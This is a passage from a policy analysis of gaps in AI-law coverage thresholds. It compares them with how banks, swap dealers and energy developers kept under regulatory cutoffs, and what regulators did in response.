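The FRONTIER Act provides for successors once the government has issued an emergency order suspending or restricting a model. The order binds the developer's affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But these provisions only prevent a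 company from escaping an existing order. The definitions that determine which developers the Act covers do not mention successors.

### Selling the model

If a developer sells only the model, the buyer may have no duties, because a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Buying a frontier model and offering it to the public doesn't meet that definition, however large the company is. The seller remains a frontier developer, but its framework and incident reports concern its own models, and it may no longer have any.

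The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same limit. The Commerce Secretary can suspend "a frontier developer's" use of a model. If the model turned out to be dangerous after the sale, it is unclear whether the Secretary could issue an order against a buyer that had never trained a model.

New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years and whenever ownership of a frontier model changes hands, so the state would at least learn of a sale. A privately held developer must list everyone who has a stake of 5% or more, or had one in the past five years, which would help the state find affiliates. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of at least 50%, so an investor that controlled one with 40% would not appear. A developer that considers itself too small to be covered files no statement.

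The section's penalty clause might cover the buyer, because it applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement on file. But the law does not define a large frontier model, and the fine is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The FRONTIER Act has similar disclosure rules, but its fine of $10,000 a day applies only to large frontier developers.

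A buyer or seller could also move abroad, but New York's law would still apply to any model deployed or operated in the state.

### Universities that transfer a model

New York's RAISE Act once had a rule for transfers of frontier models. A March 2025 version of the bill exempted universities doing academic research. It also said that if a model's original owner transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none, the recipient took over the status of large developer. The transfer rule was still in the bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025.

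A weakness of the clause was that a university could have sold the commercial rights to a company and kept a license for its own research. Because the university would have retained some rights, the company would not have taken over its status, and the university would still have been exempt for its research.

Before the 2026 amendments passed, Mondaq published an analysis that said a university would keep its exemption only if it did not later transfer its rights to a commercial entity. The amendments replaced the whole article, and the current text keeps the exemption for universities but does not include that condition.

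A private university in New York could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for research, then sell it to a company its professors founded. The university was exempt when it trained the model, and the company did not train it, so the law might cover neither. New York could reply that the exemption applies only "to the extent" that a university is doing academic research, and that selling a model is not research. If a court agreed, the university might count as a large frontier developer, since tuition, grants and hospital income can easily exceed $500 million a year. The company that offered the model to the public would still not be covered.

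Few universities could afford to train such a model alone. The gap matters more for groups of universities that share publicly funded computers, such as New York's Empire AI consortium, which the law exempts even for work other than academic research. California's law and the FRONTIER Act have no university exemption, so a university that trained a model this large could be a frontier developer under either. Neither would cover a company that bought the model unless the company also trained a frontier model of its own.

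## How financial regulators dealt with firms that stayed under thresholds

California's coverage threshold for AI developers is too new for anyone to know how developers respond to it. Banks and their customers have responded to thresholds for decades. They have split payments, slowed their growth, moved subsidiaries from one parent to another and shrunk for a few days each December. Regulators have tried to counter these tactics, with mixed success.

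Staying below a threshold isn't always evasion. If a rule exists because large firms are dangerous, a firm that really becomes smaller serves the rule's purpose. Whether a firm has evaded the rule depends on whether the danger fell along with the measured quantity.

### Splitting cash payments

American banks must tell the Treasury about any cash transaction over $10,000, so that investigators can look for laundered money and hidden income. A customer with $50,000 could once avoid the reports by making six smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" a transaction, meaning to break it up to evade the reports.

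The leading case on this offense is the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks had to file reports too, he bought a check for less than $10,000 from each of several banks.

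Ratzlaf admitted he had done this to avoid the reports. But the penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, so he argued that the government had to prove he knew splitting the money was illegal. Until 1993 the appeals courts had uniformly rejected this argument, according to the Justice Department's *2033. Structuring*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court accepted it by five votes to four. Prosecutors then had to show that a customer knew about both the bank's duty to report and the customer's own duty not to evade it, as the Justice Department's *2034. Sample Instruction* explains.

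The majority was mainly concerned that people split payments for many reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide money from a former spouse. The Court also cited an old two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, which a careful person could lawfully avoid by writing two checks for $10.

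Congress reversed the result eight months later by giving structuring its own penalty provision, which omitted the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the customer knew about the reports and split the money to avoid them, but no longer that the customer knew this was a crime. The change also exposed people like the Court's shopkeeper to prosecution. The Internal Revenue Service later seized lawfully earned money from small businesses. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from an illegal source or that somebody had split to conceal another crime.

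If a law made it an offense to divide a training run to avoid AI regulation, the same question about knowledge would arise, although a large developer with a legal department could hardly claim not to know the rule. Motive would be harder to prove, because a developer can usually give a commercial reason for training two models instead of one, whereas Ratzlaf had no reason to visit several banks except to avoid the reports.

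In this case, the banks had to report. The Treasury could also have required reports from customers but chose not to. A bank has less reason than its customer to hide a payment, but no single bank saw the whole $100,000. Similarly, a cloud provider that hosts half of a training run sees only that half.

### Banks that stopped growing

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on American banks with more than $10 billion in total assets, and many more on those with at least $50 billion. Banks in the larger group had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements, undergo stress tests and write "living wills", which are plans for closing a bank down if it fails. A 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, examined the $10 billion threshold and mentioned anecdotes of banks staying just below the $50 billion and $250 billion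 thresholds.

Statistical studies support the anecdotes. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks. Their event study, which inferred investors' expectations from market reactions to news, implied that the law would cost more for banks above the thresholds.

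Some banks later made up the lost growth. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks slowed down as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, then sped up as they crossed the threshold, mainly by buying other banks. A likely reason is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A bank with $9.8 billion that buys a competitor with $4 billion spreads that cost over $13.8 billion. If it grew to only $10.1 billion, it would have nearly the same cost and much less income to pay for it. A size threshold can therefore encourage firms to grow through mergers.

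Banks seem to have avoided only a modest cost by staying below the thresholds. Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated in 2023 that it was about $4 million a year for a bank just above the $50 billion threshold, of which only about $1 million came from that threshold. They inferred the cost from how many banks clustered below the thresholds, reasoning that more banks would have stopped there if the cost had been higher. Banks' own estimates were considerably higher. A $50 billion bank might well earn $500 million a year, so some banks were apparently willing to limit their growth to save a small share of their profits.

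Congress raised the $50 billion minimum to $100 billion in 2018. Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019) describes the tiered rules that regulators then wrote. From 2020, requirements increased at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, with a separate category for the most globally important banks.

When the thresholds changed, the clusters of banks below them moved too. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared banks' quarterly filings from 2016 through 2023. Before the change, about three-quarters of the filings from banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets came from banks below $50 billion. Afterward that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared near $90 billion, and a weaker one appeared below $250 billion. The rules probably caused both the decline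 of the old cluster and the appearance of the new ones, since another cause would be an odd coincidence.

The difference between the two new clusters supports the case for dividing duties into small steps. At $100 billion, a bank becomes subject to regulators' stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time. At $250 billion, the change is mostly that existing requirements become stricter. Even the larger step did not stop banks from growing, as five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. These numbers are too small to prove much, and inflation and the deposits that built up during the pandemic were also increasing banks' assets.

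A bank that keeps its assets at $49 billion is hard to call an evader, because it is smaller than it would otherwise have been and its failure would do somewhat less damage. But this gain in safety is tiny compared with the duties the bank avoids. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) points out that each large bank is only slightly bigger than the next one down, so there is no particular size at which a bank's failure would begin to threaten the whole system.

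*Over the Line*, a later report from the Congressional Research Service, says that a simple asset threshold minimizes the opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, although it can create "cliff" effects. The point about arbitrage is probably right for banks that try to disguise their size, because a bank would struggle to hide $5 billion of loans. It is less convincing for banks that openly manage their size, as these studies found banks doing.

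Raising the threshold removed one cluster but also left some large banks with lighter rules. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it in the new category with the lightest rules, and it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the failure partly on the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. Regulators proposed more changes to large banks' capital requirements in June 2025 and March 2026, after the period the Cleveland Fed studied.

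### Foreign banks that moved a subsidiary

Under American law, a company that controls a bank is a bank holding company and must meet the Federal Reserve's capital requirements. For many years, foreign banks' American holding companies could rely on their parents' financial strength instead of holding enough capital themselves. The Dodd-Frank Act ended this arrangement, but the change took effect several years after the law passed.

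Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 reorganized so that their main American holding companies no longer controlled a bank. Those companies stopped being bank holding companies and so would not need the extra capital. Both groups kept large trading businesses in the United States, and their American subsidiaries were about as risky as before. This was therefore a fairly pure case of avoidance, although it was lawful and regulators knew about it.

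The Federal Reserve responded with a rule that depended less on how a group had arranged its subsidiaries. Under the rule, which Gibson Dunn (2014), a law firm, called a sharp break with the Fed's earlier treatment of foreign banks, a foreign bank must create an "intermediate holding company" if it has both of the following:

- at least $50 billion in assets worldwide;
- at least $50 billion in American assets, not counting those of its branches and agencies.

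The Federal Reserve (2014) required large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under an intermediate holding company. That company must meet capital requirements whether or not it owns a bank, so a foreign bank can no longer avoid them by moving its American bank to a different parent.

The first proposal set the threshold for American assets at $10 billion, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations*. The final rule raised it to $50 billion and gave foreign banks until July 2016 to comply, a year longer than proposed. Barclays and Deutsche Bank, the two groups that had reorganized, both set up the required companies, so the rule reached them about six years after Barclays reorganized.

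The new threshold also had a gap, because it did not count the assets of a foreign bank's branches, which are offices of the bank itself with no separate capital. A foreign bank with $70 billion in American subsidiaries and $30 billion in branches could move $21 billion of loans from the subsidiaries to the branches. It would then have $49 billion in subsidiaries and would not need the holding company, although its American business would still total $100 billion. The move would have a real effect, since the parent bank is directly liable for its branches' debts. But American regulators had written the rule partly because they did not want to depend on foreign parents in a crisis.

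### Adding up affiliates' swaps

Swap regulators dealt with corporate groups from the start. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments linked to something such as an interest rate. A firm that deals in more than $8 billion of swaps over 12 months must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) as a swap dealer. The $8 billion is the contracts' face value, which is far larger than the money that changes hands. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) explains that a firm below the threshold must add the dealing of every unregistered affiliate to its own.

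Suppose three sister companies each deal in $3 billion of swaps a year. Each is below the $8 billion threshold on its own, but has to count the group's combined $9 billion and register. If one of them registers, its swaps no longer count toward the others' totals, which fall to $6 billion each. A group can therefore keep most of its companies unregistered by concentrating its dealing in one registered company. This is a reasonable outcome for the regulator, because it supervises the company that does most of the dealing.

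The level of the threshold was much less settled than the treatment of affiliates. Regulators first proposed $100 million in 2010, according to Markets Media's *CFTC raises swap dealer threshold*. In 2012 they adopted $3 billion, which they calculated as 0.001% of the estimated American market, but let firms use $8 billion for a transitional period. The CFTC extended that period twice and made $8 billion permanent in 2018. It noted that about 96% of the transactions examined in an earlier staff report already involved at least one registered dealer. It also argued that regular changes would make it harder for firms to plan.

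### Shrinking at the end of the year

Since 2016, the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital based on a score that measures how much damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, calculates the score from indicators such as a bank's size, lending to other banks and holdings of derivatives (contracts, including swaps, whose value depends on something else). The scores are grouped into wide bands, and moving up one band raises the capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

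The indicators have traditionally been year-end figures. A bank near the bottom of a band could therefore reduce its business in December, report a lower score and expand again in January. The ECB (2018) warned that this practice, called window-dressing, could lead supervisors to underestimate banks' importance.

The year-end dips also happen for other reasons, so it took a large data set to show that the scores were one cause. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks that held 97% of the world's privately traded derivatives. They compared banks that expected to be just below the next band with banks that were above a boundary or far from one. The two groups behaved alike before the capital requirement began in 2016. Afterward, the banks just below a boundary cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more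 than the others.

They attribute about €30 trillion of each year-end reduction, measured by the face value of the contracts, to the scoring rule. That is between 3% and 5% of the world total and nearly half of the year-end reduction. They are more cautious about repos, short-term loans secured by bonds, where the result depends more on each bank's type of business.

This practice is hard to defend. The danger is the same in November and January, and the banks' customers find it harder to trade in December. Because each score compares a bank with all the others, reductions by a few banks can also raise the scores of banks that did nothing.

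In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging most of the indicators over the year. It said the aim was to constrain banks' ability "to lower their G-SIB scores through window-dressing", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024). Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence. Their objection has some force for repos but is weak for derivatives, although Naylor and his co-authors work for the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank, which are hardly neutral on the question.

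How well an average works depends on how often the bank has to take a reading. Suppose a bank normally has €100 billion of some activity and cuts it to €80 billion for five days, either once a year or at the end of every quarter:

| Figure used for the score | One dip, in December | A dip every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | €80 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €95 billion | €80 billion |
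| Average of twelve month-ends | €98.3 billion | €93.3 billion |
| Average of every day | €99.7 billion | €98.9 billion |

Averaging quarterly figures might lead banks to shrink four times a year. Averaging daily figures would leave them almost nothing to gain from shrinking briefly, but daily figures cost more to collect. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reports that the Basel Committee was also asking which banks the averaging should apply to. There is no record yet of whether averaging works. The results the Committee approved in October 2025 came from its end-2024 exercise (Basel Committee, 2025).

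Most triggers in AI laws are less exposed to this problem. A model's training compute is cumulative, so a developer can't lower it temporarily around a reporting date. Annual revenue covers the whole year, so a firm can shift only the transactions near the start or end. But a threshold based on how many chips a developer owns or rents on a particular date, or how many users it has in a single month, would encourage the same behavior.

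### GE Capital and MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators that can place individual nonbank companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The law requires the Council to consider ten factors, including debt, links to other large firms and importance as a lender, rather than setting a single figure for these designations. The Council must review each designation every year. It designated four companies, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

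GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, was one of them. When it designated GE Capital in July 2013, the Council was particularly worried about the firm's commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to keep replacing. Cautious investors such as money market funds held much of this debt. If GE Capital got into trouble, they might all withdraw at once and pull their money out of other companies too.

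GE Capital then sold about $272 billion of assets, including its American banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) set out the effects when it lifted the designation:

| GE Capital | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Less than 0.1% |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
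| Unsecured long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |

GE Capital's total assets had fallen by more than half, and by the end of 2015 no money market funds held its commercial paper. General Electric had also taken over or guaranteed nearly all of its remaining debt. The Financial Stability Oversight Council voted unanimously to release the company from Federal Reserve supervision.

GE Capital's release is the clearest case of a firm shrinking in the way rulemakers wanted. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought the law was plainly meant to let companies shed the designation this way, but it described GE Capital's changes as "radical surgery" and asked whether something less drastic would have been enough. The Council's reasons do not include a number that another company could aim for, which makes it harder for a firm to plan its exit and nearly impossible for firms to cluster just below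 a cutoff.

General Electric gave four business reasons for the sales, including that the assets were worth more to other owners, but did not list designation. The company was discussing its plans with regulators in early 2015, so supervision probably had some influence, but nobody can say how much. The assets also still exist, and the largest piece, an $87 billion consumer lender called Synchrony, became an independent company. The risk from one firm's collapse fell a great deal, but some of the ordinary lending risk moved to whoever bought the loans.

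MetLife, an insurer, instead challenged its designation in court. A federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016 because the Council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into serious trouble, as its own guidance required, and had not considered the costs of designation. Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric* (2016) observed that the ruling gave other designated companies a framework for their own challenges. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year the Council had released the remaining two companies, so they never needed to use that framework.

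*Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, a Congressional Research Service report by Labonte, calls this part of the law "effectively defunct". The power is still in the statute, but it depends on officials who are willing to use it and can defend each decision in court. By contrast, banks above a numerical threshold are covered even when officials would prefer to leave them alone.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

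Researchers could find the clusters of banks because large American banks report their assets every quarter on standard forms, and accountants and examiners check the figures. No comparable records exist for training compute, so an outsider could not repeat the Cleveland Fed's study for models near 10^26 operations. Thresholds based on revenue or spending are more like the banking thresholds, because companies already keep audited accounts of both.

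The CFTC's experience with commodity swaps is probably a better guide to compute. When its staff tried to add up the face value of swaps on things like oil and grain, the contracts used different units, grades and locations, and the industry had no standard way to convert them. Staff had to count transactions and trading partners instead. The reports also did not record why a firm had entered into a swap, so staff had to guess which firms were dealing. To compare developers' compute, regulators will need a standard form before the data arrive, with separate lines for items such as synthetic data and abandoned runs.

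There are too few frontier developers for statistical analysis to be reliable, even with perfect accounts. The Cleveland Fed did not analyze the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it. A supervisor of AI developers would have to examine them one at a time, as the Council did with GE Capital.

A bank that grows by 5% a year takes about 14 years to double in size, so it can stay below a threshold for a long time without falling far behind. The compute used in the largest AI training runs, by contrast, has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, doubling in less than six months. A developer that stopped at 10^26 operations would soon fall behind its competitors unless its methods improved quickly, which should discourage it from staying there for long. But delays that banking regulators can tolerate would be much more serious in AI. Foreign banks had more than two years to set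 up their holding companies, and in two years at that rate the largest training run would grow about 21-fold.

An AI developer would also find it harder to leave supervision the way GE Capital did, by selling assets. Once GE Capital sold a loan, it no longer held it, and the buyer's records could confirm the sale. A developer that sells or deletes a model can keep a copy of the weights, and its staff will still know how to train another. Before releasing the developer from supervision, a regulator would need evidence that the copies were gone and that the company had given up the chips or the plans for a successor.

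## How energy regulators dealt with projects sized to thresholds

Developers in the United States and England have spaced and sized power plants to fit under thresholds, and regulators have had to decide what counts as one plant and which of its figures to use. These problems arose even though a power plant, which stays in one place and has its output metered, should be easier to measure than a bank. Other energy thresholds stopped working because the industry changed, whether or not anyone was trying to avoid them.

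### Wind and solar projects just over a mile apart

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) requires American electric utilities to buy power from small renewable plants at the price they would otherwise have paid to generate or buy it. Since 2005 there have been exceptions for plants that can sell in competitive markets. Because a utility may have to buy power it doesn't need, the law limits the benefit to plants with a capacity of at most 80 megawatts (MW). Greentech Media's *How Calculating FERC’s 1-Mile Rule Could Affect Renewable Energy Projects* points out that a developer that depends on the compulsory sale has an incentive to configure each project to fit within 80 MW. AI developers would also have a reason to look small, though they would do so to avoid a duty rather than to gain a benefit.

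To stop companies from simply splitting up a plant, Congress counted its capacity "together with any other facilities located at the same site", but it let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decide what a site was. In 1980 FERC ruled that two plants were at the same site if they had the same owner, used the same energy resource and were within a mile of each other. Plants farther apart counted as separate. A company planning a 240 MW wind project could therefore build three groups of turbines, each just over a mile from the next, and qualify for the benefit three times.

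*SEIA v. FERC* (2023), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the rule's replacement, recounts how FERC defended the fixed distance for decades. FERC thought that letting utilities challenge individual cases would be "burdensome and confusing", and that the lawsuits would discourage the small plants Congress wanted. Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor* describes how FERC settled a dispute over the rule by confirming that developers could rely on the distance alone.

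Even a fixed distance can cause disputes about where to measure from. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Questions Wind Farms on Calculation of PURPA’s One-Mile Rule*, the developer Beaver Creek wanted to measure from the weighted center of each group of turbines instead of from the turbines. Suppose two groups are each four miles across, and their nearest turbines are half a mile apart. The centers would be about 4.5 miles apart, so the plants would be separate by Beaver Creek's method but at the same site if FERC measured between the nearest turbines.

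FERC replaced the rule in 2020 with Order 872, which it published in the Federal Register (2020). The order measures between pieces of generating equipment, such as turbines or solar panels, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC's Revised PURPA Regulations Give States More Flexibility* (2020) explains. It also lets utilities and others challenge plants at intermediate distances:

| Distance between affiliated plants using the same resource | 1980 rule | 2020 rule |
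|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site | Same site |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Separate sites | Separate sites, unless a challenger shows otherwise |
| Ten miles or more | Separate sites | Separate sites |

A challenger can cite shared grid connections, control equipment, land leases, financing or engineering contracts, or the fact that the same company built both plants within 12 months. No single factor decides the case. The challenger must support its claims with documents or sworn statements, and the developer can submit its own evidence in advance.

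FERC can also treat two companies as affiliates if they are unlikely to bargain with each other at arm's length, even when they don't meet the other parts of its definition. The state AI laws define affiliates only by control. A test like FERC's might cover a cloud company that greatly influences a laboratory without controlling it.

### How good the evidence was

FERC found that some developers had divided large projects and placed the parts slightly more than a mile apart. It gave examples but didn't estimate how much power had qualified this way under the old one-mile rule, and it conceded that the practice "may not be an everyday occurrence". Utilities supported the finding, while solar companies disputed it. One developer, sPower, asked how anyone could circumvent a clear rule by complying with it. The question is a fair defense of the developers, but it doesn't show that the rule reserved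 the benefit for small plants.

The choice of ten miles had less support. Terna Energy, a wind company, calculated that the area in which a related project could count against a plant would grow from about three square miles to more than 300. NorthWestern Energy, a utility, thought ten miles was too short for Montana. FERC acknowledged that the right distance was debatable.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the new site rule anyway. It reasoned that an agency often has to choose one number from a range of reasonable ones, and that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour isn't arbitrary just because 50 or 60 would work equally well. The court also found that FERC should have prepared an environmental assessment of the order, but left the order in force while FERC addressed the omission.

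Developers also have innocent reasons to build close together. North Carolina officials told FERC that their state's rules encourage building plants near substations, so projects cluster naturally. Borrego Solar, a developer, said that unrelated companies sometimes build near one another and later sell to the same buyer. FERC replied that the buyer should check the locations before it buys. Unlike a fixed one-mile rule, the new rule requires someone to distinguish these cases from deliberate division, and legitimate developers bear some of that burden.

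FERC lets existing plants keep their status under the old rule until they make a "substantive" change, such as changing capacity by at least 1 MW or 5%, or ownership by at least 10%. This protects companies that relied on the old distance when they built, including those that had exploited it. It can also lead to disputes over what counts as substantive. In FERC's *Dalreed Solar LLC* (2022), a utility argued that a solar company had made a substantive change just by listing its affiliated plants within ten miles for the first time.

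### Which part of a solar plant to measure

Broadview Solar, a project in Montana, led to a dispute about capacity itself. Its panels can produce 160 MW and its battery can discharge 50 MW, both as direct current. The grid uses alternating current, and the inverters that convert the power can put out only 80 MW at a time. If Broadview qualified as a small plant, NorthWestern would have to buy its power. The parties and judges proposed four ways to count its capacity:

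| What to count | Capacity | Within the 80 MW limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The panels alone | 160 MW | No |
| The panels plus the battery | 210 MW | No |
| Power sent to the grid plus power charging the battery | 130 MW | No |
| The most power the plant can send to the grid | 80 MW | Yes |

FERC rejected Broadview's application in September 2020 because of the size of the panels. Six months later it reversed itself and returned to its practice since 1981 of counting the power that the whole plant could send out. A federal appeals court upheld this in 2023 under a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 and told the appeals court to reconsider.

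In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC*, decided on September 9, 2025, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel concluded that FERC's reading of the statute was the best one even without deference. They emphasized that the statute limits the capacity of a "facility", which includes the inverters, and that the grid can use only alternating current. When the panels are already supplying 80 MW to the grid, the battery can't add any more.

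Judge Justin Walker dissented, arguing that the plant has produced the power that charges its battery, even if it delivers that power later. On a sunny day it can therefore produce 80 MW for the grid and 50 MW for the battery at the same time. He also noted that Broadview was one of four similar solar projects in a complex that could deliver 620 MW. FERC assessed Broadview separately because it was more than a mile from the others.

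Opponents had accused Broadview of gaming the limit. FERC replied that the design was a permissible way to make a solar plant's output steadier. With the battery, the plant can deliver 80 MW about 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% to 30% for a solar plant without one. If the midpoints of these ranges are the shares of a year spent at full output, the battery raises annual deliveries from about 193,000 to 263,000 megawatt-hours, so NorthWestern has to buy over a third more electricity even though Broadview's peak stays at 80 MW.

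The majority's reading fits a law that limits capacity but not annual output. But a limit on peak power does little to control how much electricity a utility must buy. An AI law that measured a cluster's peak computing speed would have a similar weakness, because a developer could complete the same training run on a slower cluster by taking longer. The state laws and the EU's AI Act avoid this by counting total operations.

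The litigation also shows how long a dispute can last when a measured quantity is left undefined. Broadview applied in 2019, and it took about six years to establish what "power production capacity" meant. Stoel Rives' *D.C. Circuit Affirms FERC's Definition of "Power Production Capacity" in Broadview Solar* advises developers that a plant with more than 200 MW of direct-current equipment can now qualify if its inverters limit output to 80 MW. FERC's power to define a "site" is less vulnerable to the end of judicial deference, because Congress expressly gave FERC that decision.

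### English solar farms at 49.9 MW

For years, a solar farm in England of more than 50 MW needed consent from the national government, while a smaller one needed only permission from the local council. The national process is long and expensive, so many developers proposed farms of 49.9 MW. The government raised the threshold to 100 MW at the end of 2025, partly because the old one was limiting the size of projects.

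National planning policy has measured a solar farm's capacity at its inverters since 2024, as FERC does. A developer can therefore install more panels than the inverters can use at midday and still report 49.9 MW. The extra panels produce more electricity in the morning and evening, but they also take up more land, and neighbors usually object to the land use. A threshold based on area would reflect that objection better.

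Some farms were probably smaller than their sites allowed, which reduced the country's electricity supply without improving planning decisions. With the threshold at 100 MW, fewer developers will have to decide whether to build smaller, but those planning farms of 110 or 120 MW now have a reason to stop at 99.9 MW. American banks similarly clustered just below their new threshold after Congress moved it.

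### Plants that the grid rules missed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for keeping the grid stable, subject to FERC's approval. Membership is voluntary, but companies that meet NERC's criteria must register and obey its rules. Registration with NERC is therefore a useful model for compulsory oversight of AI developers by an industry body.

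NERC's rules generally cover equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more. For power plants connected at that level, they traditionally covered single generators above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and whole plants above 75 MVA. For most plants, capacity in MVA is close to capacity in MW. The thresholds suited a grid that relied on a limited number of large turbines. A solar farm consists of many small units, so normally only the 75 MVA threshold mattered, and a 60 MVA farm was exempt.

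One such farm has little effect on the grid, but ten have the capacity of a large coal-fired unit. They may also all react the same way to a disturbance, because software controls their inverters. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power within moments, although the fire had not damaged the solar plants. Solar, wind and battery plants below the thresholds can add to this danger even if their owners chose the size for purely commercial reasons.

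In June 2024 FERC approved a lower threshold for plants that use inverters, covering those with a total capacity of at least 20 MVA that connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC set May 15, 2026, almost ten years after the California fire, as the date for the newly covered companies to come under NERC's rules. The order did not cover smaller generators on local distribution networks, according to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*.

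Changing the threshold did not settle what the newly covered companies had to do. Steptoe explains that NERC had not given FERC a list of the standards that would apply to them. The terms "generator owner" and "generator operator" also needed new definitions, which NERC asked FERC in August 2025 to approve, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*. PolicyRisk's *FERC Revises Power Grid Data Collection Drudgery* (2025) dates FERC's approval to October 1, 2025. An AI regulator that lowered a compute threshold could have the same problem if its other rules still used the old definition of a covered developer.

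The new threshold also covered some plants that developers had sized to avoid a different rule. Steptoe notes that many developers of small plants aim to reach but not exceed 20 MW, because a larger plant loses an exemption from federal rate regulation. The exemption includes plants of exactly 20 MW, and NERC's new rule starts at 20 MVA, so a plant built to the exemption's limit can fall under NERC's rules.

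### Separating a plant's control systems

NERC's cybersecurity standards sort control systems by how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. At power plants, a control system shared by several generating units is rated "medium impact" if it could, within 15 minutes, disrupt units at one location with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 MW. Operators generally have lighter duties for systems below that threshold.

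Suppose a plant has four 500 MW units. If one system controls all four, it can affect 2,000 MW and is above the threshold. If the owner instead installs two independent systems that control two units each, each system can affect only 1,000 MW and is below it. The plant is the same size but the owner has fewer duties, so this superficially resembles a bank customer splitting a deposit.

Separating the control systems limits how much power one failure can take off the grid, whereas splitting a bank deposit leaves the total unchanged. NERC based the threshold on how much power a shared system can affect, so an owner who reduces that amount has done what the rule encourages. But if both systems still rely on a component that can stop all four units, the danger hasn't fallen and the lower classification is wrong. An inspector has to examine the connections, because the owner's diagram may leave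 some out.

Splitting a training run between two companies and then combining the work does not reduce the danger in this way, because the finished model has the same abilities. Two laboratories with separate staff, security and models would be more like the power plant with independent controls, because a thief who broke into one would get only that laboratory's model.

NERC has also proposed a threshold for the control centers that operate transmission lines (Federal Register, 2026). Each line that a center monitors and controls would receive a weighted value, and the threshold for the total would be 6,000. NERC chose that figure after a field test, which is better support than FERC had for its ten-mile threshold. Because the values are added together, a center could exceed the threshold even if none of its lines is very important.

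### Data centers and what their meters show

Technical change has now created the same problem with the data centers where developers train AI models. NERC has documented several disturbances in which large computing sites caused or contributed to grid instability, according to the National Law Review. A data center that suddenly stops drawing power can disrupt the grid much as a power plant that suddenly stops generating can, but NERC had no registration category for such sites.

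NERC proposed criteria for a "computational load entity" on April 1, 2026. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), the first version would have covered sites that draw at least 20 MW, connect at 60 kilovolts and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment. The last condition limits the rule by type of business, so a steel mill with a small server room would be exempt.

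FERC (2026) thought NERC's voluntary timetable too uncertain, so in July it ordered NERC to submit registration criteria and at least one reliability standard for these sites by December 31. The Troutman Energy Report says that NERC (2026) then replaced the single category with two, for the owners and the operators of computing sites, and on October 21 asked FERC to approve them. The owner and operator may be different companies, for example when a landlord owns the building and an AI laboratory runs the machines.

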